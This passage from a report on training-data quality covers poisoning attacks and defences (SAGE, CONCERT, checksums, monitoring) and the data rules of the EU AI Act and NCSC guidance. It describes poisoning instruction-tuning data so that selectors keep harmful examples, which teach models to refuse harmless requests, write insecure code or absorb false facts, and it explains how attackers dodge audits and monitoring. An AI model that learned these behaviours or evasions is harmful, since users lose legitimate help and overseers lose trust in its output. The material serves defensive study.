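They also proved a theorem about why loss cannot keep planted examples out. The attacker takes examples from the group whose labels the model predicts most confidently and gives them the opposite label. Let μ_c be the average probability that the model gives to the labels of a genuine group, and μ_p the average for the planted examples. A planted example then has a higher loss than a genuine one with probability above 1 − ε, provided that

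σ ≤ √(1/√(1 − ε) − 1) × (μ_c − μ_p)/2

where σ is the standard deviation of the probabilities, which the theorem assumes is the same for both. If μ_c is 0.5, μ_p is 0.1 and ε is 10%, then σ can be at most about 0.047. A real network's probabilities probably vary much more than this between pictures.

Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues call this an impossibility result, but it applies only to methods that give more weight to every example above a certain loss, which will include the poison. A method that deleted the examples with the very highest loss and gave more weight to those just below them could still work. But the gap between planted examples and those of the rarest group may be too small to use, since EPIC deleted both at similar rates.

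The same conflict appears without an attacker. In the MNIST experiment by Sanyal and colleagues, adversarial training seemed to be an accurate filter because nearly all the training images that the network failed to fit had random labels. On CIFAR-10, however, such networks also failed to fit unusual images with correct labels. The researchers found pairs of very similar images, one from the training set and one from the test set, that an ordinary network classified correctly and an adversarially trained one misclassified. The training images it failed to fit had higher memorisation scores than others in their categories, as expected for rare cases under Feldman's theory. Stronger adversarial training reduced accuracy on unaltered test images from 95% to 82%, and the researchers attribute part of the loss to these rare cases.

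### How much corruption a small group can survive

No method can recover information that the corrupted data no longer contain. Konstantinov and Lampert (2021), in *Fairness-Aware PAC Learning from Corrupted Data*, proved that an adversary who corrupts a fixed share of the data can, in some situations, force any learner to treat groups unfairly, however much data it has. The adversary can cause more unfairness when one of the groups is small.

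The same amount of corruption can make a larger share of a small group's examples ambiguous. Suppose an adversary can replace a random 1% of 100,000 examples with anything it likes. If a group makes up 10% of the data, about 9,900 of its genuine examples remain, and the 1,000 planted examples can contradict only about a tenth of them. If the group makes up 1%, about 990 remain, and the planted examples can contradict them all. The share of a group that the adversary can make ambiguous is therefore roughly the corrupted share of the data divided by the group's share. Collecting more data in the same way changes neither share, so developers have to raise the group's share or reduce the corruption.

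### What human reviewers can and cannot settle

A person can usually tell a snowy 50 sign from a clear one with the wrong label, even when the model's loss is the same for both. Developers can therefore send suspicious examples to a reviewer instead of deleting them. If a filter flags 2,000 of the 100,000 photographs and each takes 67 seconds to review, as it did for the ImageNet experts, the work takes about 37 hours. Manual review is practical for a road-sign dataset of this size, but not for billions of web pages.

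Reviewers are much worse at spotting poisoned pictures that carry the correct label. In these clean-label attacks, the attacker changes the picture too slightly for people to notice. Han and colleagues cite an experiment by Zeng and others in which 48 professional annotators inspected the results of 16 attacks. The annotators missed over 86% of the poisoned pictures with correct labels, about as many as they would have missed by guessing.

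### A filter that starts from known poison

SAGE, the filter that Han and colleagues introduced in 2026, starts from a few examples that a forensic expert has confirmed as clean or poisoned. For CIFAR-10, they used 22 of these, two clean pictures from each of the ten categories and two poisoned ones. That is too few to train a detector. Instead, they trained a network on CIFAR-100, a separate collection, to place similar pictures close together. SAGE uses this network to compare every other training picture with the 22 known ones:

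estimated chance of poison = (total weight of the known poisoned examples) ÷ (total weight of all known examples)

Each known example has the weight exp(τ × similarity), where τ controls how much the closest matches dominate. Suppose τ is 13 and a picture has a similarity of 0.5 to all 20 clean examples. If its similarity to both poisoned examples is 0.8, the estimate is 83%, and SAGE removes the picture. If that similarity is 0.6, the estimate is 27%, and SAGE keeps the picture.

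The researchers tested SAGE against three clean-label attacks at three strengths, using 500 poisoned pictures each time. In each of the nine tests, SAGE found at least 480 of them on average, and the attacks then succeeded at most 5% of the time. It removed between 1.5% and 2% of the training set, though a third to a half of what it removed was harmless. In one test, SAGE and another defence, EPIC, both reduced attack success to 5%, but SAGE removed about 900 pictures and EPIC about 20,000.

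SAGE performed less well in other tests. On TinyImageNet, it found only about half of the poisoned data, although this was enough to reduce attack success from 30% to 10%. It reduced the success rates of four backdoor attacks from about 90% or more to between 13% and 46%. Test accuracy fell by up to five percentage points in the CIFAR-10 tests of the first three attacks.

When the researchers picked the verified clean examples at random, SAGE wrongly removed 1,500 to 2,200 harmless pictures, several times as many as when they took the same number from each category. This suggests that rare kinds of pictures with no verified example might also be wrongly removed, but the researchers did not test rare groups within a category.

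SAGE needs two confirmed poisoned pictures, so someone must already have discovered the attack. It also assumes that the remaining poisoned pictures resemble those two. An attacker who knows this could make the poisoned pictures more varied, though this might weaken the attack. Han and colleagues call this the most fundamental threat to their method but did not test it.

### When data selection favours the attacker

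Developers of language models often collect more fine-tuning examples than they need and use a program, called a selector, to keep the best ones. Some selectors favour examples that are difficult for a model, while others use a model to grade each example's quality. *Characterizing and Defending Utility-Hijacking in Instruction-Tuning Data Selection* (Ren, Lou and colleagues, 2026) found that a dishonest supplier can choose harmful examples that the selector will score highly and therefore keep.

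They measured the effect with an enrichment factor:

E = share of poison among the selected examples ÷ share of poison among all the examples

A factor below 1 means the selector removes poison faster than ordinary data, and a factor above 1 means it concentrates the poison. In the main experiments, poison made up 9 to 10% of the examples and the selector kept the top 15%. One type of poison taught a model to refuse harmless requests. With one selector, its factor was 1.21 when the supplier ignored the selector and 6.07 when the supplier adapted to it. The fine-tuned model's refusal rate on the test rose from 0% to 94%.

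Another selector could keep only 15% of the examples, but it kept all of the poison containing insecure code. This raised the poison's share of the data by a factor of 6.67, the highest possible. The resulting model wrote insecure code in up to 56 of 90 tests, compared with none for a model trained on clean data.

No selector was safe against every kind of poison. One rejected all of the insecure code but concentrated the refusals, while another avoided concentrating the refusals but kept the insecure code. Using a more capable model for scoring made the problem worse. For poison containing false facts, the concentration factor rose from 2.84 with a small scoring model to 7.04 with a large one.

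The CONCERT defence has two parts. The first checks whether any supplier's examples pass the selector far more often than expected by chance. The second ranks every example with two selectors that tend to disagree and keeps the examples whose *worse* rank is best. An example in the top 2% for one selector and the top 60% for the other counts as 60%, so it is unlikely to pass.

The second part removed all the insecure code from the selected data and reduced the factor for false facts from 3.59 to 0.67. The model trained on the new selection wrote no insecure code in the tests, and the damage from false facts fell by 75%. The new selection kept at least about 90% of the valuable clean examples that the original selector had chosen.

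CONCERT did well against an attacker who knew how it worked and chose examples that both selectors would rank highly. The insecure code still did not get through, and in a separate test the factor for false facts rose only from 0.44 to 0.56. But this attacker could only choose from examples generated by a fixed program, and Ren and colleagues did not test one who generated new examples for this purpose. They also measured how many clean examples survived overall, but did not measure how many of those came from rare subjects. An unusual but useful example that only one selector ranks highly would fail the same test as the poison.

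### Protections that do not judge content

Some protections check where the data came from, whether anything has changed, or how the finished system behaves, without requiring anyone to decide whether an example looks wrong.

**Provenance records** show who supplied each example, when, and how it was processed. Once developers find a bad example, whether accidental or malicious, they can use the records to check everything else from the same source. Records can also reveal patterns that no single example shows. Suppose a supplier provides 1,000 of 10,000 examples and a selector keeps 1,500. About 150 of those should come from that supplier, and chance rarely changes this number by more than 30. If 900 do, the supplier is either unusually good or has learned to tailor its examples to the selector.

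An attacker who knows about such checks can use several identities. When Ren and colleagues divided the poison among six suppliers, the more sensitive version of their audit detected at most 48% of them, depending on the type of poison.

Checksums show whether a file has changed. A checksum is a short code that a program computes from a file's contents, and with a modern cryptographic method, it is practically impossible to make a different file with the same code. If the maker of an image index publishes a checksum for each picture, anyone who downloads the collection can reject pictures that the new owner of an expired domain has substituted. Checksums also catch accidental damage during copying and storage.

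Checksums work even against an attacker who knows about them, provided the attacker cannot also replace the published codes. They cannot detect a file that was wrong from the start. Cloudflare's oversized file would have passed a checksum computed after the faulty query, but a size check could have stopped it. Checksums also reject files with harmless changes, such as a picture that a website has saved in a smaller format, so strict checking can shrink a collection.

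**A small trusted set** contains examples that the developers have carefully verified. They can use it to measure accuracy without annotators' habitual mistakes distorting the result, to estimate how often labels are wrong, or to supply examples to a filter such as SAGE. It can include rare groups in whatever numbers the developers need. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues suggest that a balanced and clean set might ease the conflict between cleaning and coverage, but warn that balance and cleanliness are both hard to achieve.

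An attacker who gets even a little poisoned data into the trusted set can do great damage. Han and colleagues report that five defences that rely on a trusted set failed when less than 1% of it was poisoned. One of them performed worse than random selection when a single image out of 100 was poisoned. Developers who take the trusted photographs themselves and keep them private are much better protected than those who pick examples from the suspect dataset.

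**Refusal on unfamiliar inputs** protects against coverage gaps after training. When an input lies too far from the training data, the system gives no answer or asks a person. In the road-sign car, this could mean handing control to the driver. If the makers set the distance limit so that the system refuses 1% of ordinary summer photographs, it may refuse far more on a snowy day. Refusing is better than misreading signs without warning, but people in poorly represented groups will also be refused most often.

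Attackers can get around this protection. An adversarial example may lie close to ordinary training data, and a backdoor's trigger is already in the network's training data. An attacker who only wants to disrupt the system can also make it refuse by giving it strange inputs.

**Monitoring** means comparing the system's inputs, outputs and errors with what the developers expect. It works best for faults that affect many cases at once. A drifting sensor changes the average reading, and when Cloudflare's software gave every request a bot score of 0, a chart of scores would have shown the fault immediately. To find a fault that affects only a small group, developers have to track that group separately.

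Even careful monitoring can miss rare, targeted failures. In the insecure-code experiment, the poisoned models' scores on a standard programming test changed by less than half a percentage point on average, and only a test for insecure code revealed the problem. An attacker who knows what the developers monitor can target behaviour they don't, so developers need to test for specific harms as well as general ability. They also need someone with the time and authority to respond to alerts, which are useless if people set them aside, as reportedly happened before the strike in Minab.

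## What do laws and security standards ask of training data?

Under both the EU's AI Act and the UK's security guidance, developers should check training data for errors, whatever the cause. The Act has separate requirements for how the finished system must withstand accidents and attacks, and some other guidance covers only attacks. The Act's data requirements start to apply in December 2027, while the guidance is already available but voluntary.

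### What the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose. Its data quality requirements apply to systems it classes as high-risk. Article 10 covers the data and Article 15 covers the finished system.

The European Commission's *Article 10* page, which gives the text as amended in July 2026, says data for training and testing must be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, error-free and complete for the system's intended purpose. An explanatory passage of the law, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 67*, applies the same criteria to labels. Article 10 also requires developers to examine where the data came from, how people labelled, cleaned and updated them, and whether they contain biases that could harm people. Developers must also identify gaps that prevent compliance and work out how to fill them.

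These duties apply whether an error was an accident or sabotage, and they cover the roughly 100 wrong labels in the road-sign recogniser's test set as well as those in its training data.

Article 15 covers accidents and attacks in separate paragraphs (European Commission, *Article 15*). Paragraph 4 requires systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults within the system or its surroundings. Paragraph 5 requires resilience against unauthorised third parties who exploit a system's vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, developers must take measures against data poisoning, adversarial examples and "model flaws". An accidental fault therefore comes under paragraph 5 if someone could exploit it.

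An annotator who sabotages labels fits this scheme less well. Annotators have permission to edit the data, so they are not obviously "unauthorised third parties". However, the paragraph later refers to attacks on training data without limiting them to unauthorised third parties.

Machine learning researchers use the term "robustness" differently from the AI Act. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that in their field it concerns unwanted changes in a model's output from both adversarial and non-adversarial causes, including faults in the training data. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act, some systems that satisfy the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of digital products, count as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements. Because the AI Act treats attacks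 and accidents separately, a company could then show resistance to attacks under the Cyber Resilience Act and resilience to accidents under the AI Act, even when a single data fault leaves a system vulnerable to both.

### Which systems, and from when

The duties start on two dates, which Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) sets out:

- **2 December 2027** for listed uses, including recruitment, credit scoring, education, biometrics, critical infrastructure and law enforcement.
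- **2 August 2028** for AI that is a safety component of certain regulated products, or is itself such a product. Examples include medical devices, toys and lifts.

The first group was due to comply from August 2026, but the EU postponed the duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

A system put on the market before the duties start to apply to it is exempt unless its maker significantly changes the design, though systems for public authorities have a separate rule. The amending regulation's explanation of this exemption does not mention retraining on better data. If retraining counted as a significant change, a company would have a reason to leave a known data fault uncorrected.

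Articles 10 and 15 do not apply directly to some products, including motor vehicles. The European Parliament and Council say that the laws on those products will incorporate corresponding requirements "in due course". The makers of a recogniser built into a car would therefore have to follow vehicle law. If a road authority used the same software to keep traffic safe, the rules on critical infrastructure could apply directly.

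The Act also excludes systems used exclusively for military purposes, according to the marked-up copy in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), so even in Europe it would not have required anyone to update a targeting database like the one in the Minab case. Companies that make general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have had separate duties since August 2025. Legal 500 lists these duties as technical documentation, a copyright policy and a published summary of the training content. None of them requires the content to be accurate or complete.

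### What security agencies advise

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) treats accidental mislabelling and poisoning as parts of one problem. Its *Principles for the security of machine learning* (2022) explains that whoever creates and labels the data directly influences the model. It recommends having several people label each item, with an alert when they disagree, and auditing random samples of labels in datasets from outside suppliers. These checks can reveal mistakes as well as sabotage.

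If two people make mistakes independently, comparing their labels is more likely to reveal the low-sun errors than auditing a random sample. Suppose each person labels the 100 low-sun photographs of signs reading 50 and misreads half of them as 80. They will disagree on about 50 photographs, which should draw attention to the problem, though they would disagree on fewer if they tended to misread the same ones. An auditor who checks a random 1,000 of the 100,000 labels has only about a 39% chance of seeing even one of the 50 wrong low-sun labels. The audit would give a fair estimate of the overall error rate but would not show where the errors cluster.

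The guidance also includes measures for annotators. Training them reduces mistakes, while vetting them and limiting how much of the dataset each can access reduces the risk of sabotage. The NCSC recommends methods for detecting poisoned data only as a last resort, because researchers have tested them mainly in academic settings.

The guidance deals with failing sensors and situations missing from the training data mostly through their effects. Developers should plan for errors to rise suddenly after an attack, when the data drifts, or when an input is unlike the training examples. They also need a way to notice the rise, since they cannot rely on the model to detect it. This advice is sensible, though it is harder to find out which inputs the dataset lacks than to plan for unusual ones.

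The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, focused on attacks. Its *Securing Machine Learning Algorithms* (2021) drew on more than 200 documents to match threats, such as data poisoning, with protective measures. It concluded that ordinary security measures needed additions specific to machine learning, but that nobody had validated these in depth. It also found that some measures reduced performance. Later experiments showed such a trade-off when filters for poisoned data also removed rare examples.

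NIST's 2025 taxonomy separates the two causes further, since it covers only attacks and so gives developers no reason to count snowy photographs.

### What the recogniser's makers would have to look for

The table applies three of these documents to the road-sign recogniser, supposing that Articles 10 and 15 apply to it.

| Fault | AI Act | NCSC | NIST's taxonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 wrong labels | Errors under Article 10 | Use several labellers and random audits | Not included |
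| Pictures from a failing camera | Errors under Article 10 in the training data, and a fault under Article 15 in use | Plan for a rise in errors | Not included |
| Photographs of an old sign design | Article 10 covers relevance and updating | Plan for drift in the data | Not included |
| Only 20 snowy signs | A gap under Article 10 if the intended use includes winter | Plan for inputs unlike the training data | Not included |
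| Labels altered by a saboteur | Errors under Article 10 and poisoning under Article 15 | Vet labellers and limit their access | Data poisoning |
| A sticker that causes a misreading | An attack under Article 15 | Consider adversarial training | Adversarial example |

Of the three, only the AI Act is legally binding, but its Article 10 sets no numerical threshold for data quality. A regulator would have to decide whether a dataset with 1% of its labels wrong is as close to error-free as the makers could reasonably get.

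The documents also differ in the evidence they expect developers to keep. The Act requires companies to prepare technical documentation that demonstrates compliance and lets authorities assess it, though smaller companies can use a simplified form. The instructions for use must state the system's accuracy and how the makers measured it. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15*, an unofficial checklist from a German research institute, suggests documenting error rates and known limits, and keeping reports of tests under difficult or imperfect conditions. The NCSC advises developers to document how they create and manage assets such as datasets, but says its principles are not a checklist.

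Keeping such records also creates a security risk. The NCSC warns that details of a model's performance and training data can help attackers, and a list of coverage gaps would be especially useful. Under the Act, the technical documentation goes to authorities and official assessors instead of being published, which limits this risk. The accuracy figure in the instructions gives both buyers and attackers less information than the documentation would.

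### Representative of what?

The Commission's original 2021 proposal required data to be representative, free of errors and complete, without the qualifications now in the text. Critics doubted that anyone could enforce this. Whether a dataset is representative depends on what it is meant to represent, and the 20 snowy photographs could be plenty for a car sold in Malta and far too few for one sold in Finland.

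Whether a label is an error also depends on what the data is for. Suppose a sign shows 50 above a small plate that limits the rule to lorries. The label "speed limit 50" is correct in an inventory of signs but wrong in data for training a system that sets a car's speed.

The final law addresses the objection by tying the requirements to the system's intended purpose. Osborne Clarke's copy of the law defines this as the use the provider intends, including its context and conditions, as described in the instructions, advertising and technical documentation. An inspector can then compare the data with a written description.

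This makes the duty easier to check, but it lets the company define the intended purpose. The makers of the recogniser could avoid fixing their coverage gap by stating that the system is not for use in snow. The reference to advertising limits this somewhat, since a company that advertises its car on snowy roads could hardly claim that snow is outside its purpose. Narrowing the purpose does not stop an attacker, who can choose inputs the instructions exclude. Article 15's paragraph on attacks refers to the relevant circumstances and risks instead of the intended purpose, so it may give companies less room to avoid the problem this way.

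Even with an agreed purpose, "representative" can mean two things. One is that each situation has the same share of the data as it has in the world. If snow covers one sign in 500 over a year, a collection of 100,000 photographs should include 200 snowy signs, and a test set of 10,000 should include 20. By Hoeffding's inequality, 20 photographs give an estimate of the error rate on snowy signs that is accurate only to within about 30 percentage points, with 95% confidence.

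The word can also mean that the data contain enough examples of each important situation to train and test the system on it. Developers would then need to collect a larger share of snowy signs than occurs naturally. Article 10 requires "appropriate statistical properties" but doesn't specify which of the two meanings applies. It does let developers meet the criteria by combining datasets, so they could add a separate winter dataset. The second meaning is better for safety and fits the separate duty to look for gaps, though somebody must still decide which situations are important.

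For systems that affect people, Article 10 specifically mentions the groups on whom developers intend to use them. To check whether a face recogniser works equally well for different ethnic groups, developers may need to know people's ethnicity, which EU law protects as sensitive data. The 2026 amendment lets them use such data to detect and correct bias if other data, including synthetic data, would not be effective. They must delete it once they have corrected the bias, or earlier if its retention period ends. A later inspector may have to rely on the developers' recorded results, because the data needed to repeat the test will be gone.

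"Free of errors" is hard to verify even when everyone agrees on the right labels. An auditor who checks 1,000 random labels and finds no mistakes can conclude with 95% confidence only that at most about 0.3% of all labels are wrong, which could be 300 in a collection of 100,000. The law's qualification, "to the best extent possible", is therefore necessary, but it leaves open how much checking is enough.

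### The unfinished standards

Technical standards could settle some of these questions. The EU recognises some as harmonised standards, and regulators presume that a company following one meets the legal requirements it covers. European standards bodies missed two deadlines for finishing the harmonised standards for high-risk AI, first April 2025 and then August 2025, according to a European Parliament research note summarised by the Cypriot newspaper *Politis* (2026).

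The first standard arrived in October 2026. The law firm Arthur Cox explains in *Horizon Scanner* (2026) that it covers companies' quality management systems under Article 17, and that following it creates no presumption that their data meet Article 10. The other standards were still in development that month. Because the new legal dates are fixed, developers may have to comply with Article 10 before a harmonised standard on data exists.

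A draft European standard on datasets, prEN 18284, addresses the dispute most directly. *Artificial Intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, describes metrics for representativeness, relevance, completeness and correctness. Such metrics can show how closely a dataset matches a population, but someone has to choose that population first.

An international standard may fill part of the gap. The Bulgarian newspaper *24 Chasa* (2026) reported that officials at a Chinese government press conference in November 2026 said the EU had adopted a data-quality standard developed under Chinese leadership. Genorma's catalogue entry *prEN ISO/IEC 5259-4* (2024) describes the standard as a framework for organising data-quality work, including the labelling of training data. Its adoption as a European standard would create a presumption of compliance with the AI Act only if the Commission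 also published a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal as a harmonised standard.

These choices will largely decide what "representative" means in practice, and outsiders have had trouble following how the standards bodies make them. *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (European Ombudsman, 2026), published on 27 November, reports that Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission to make the process more open.
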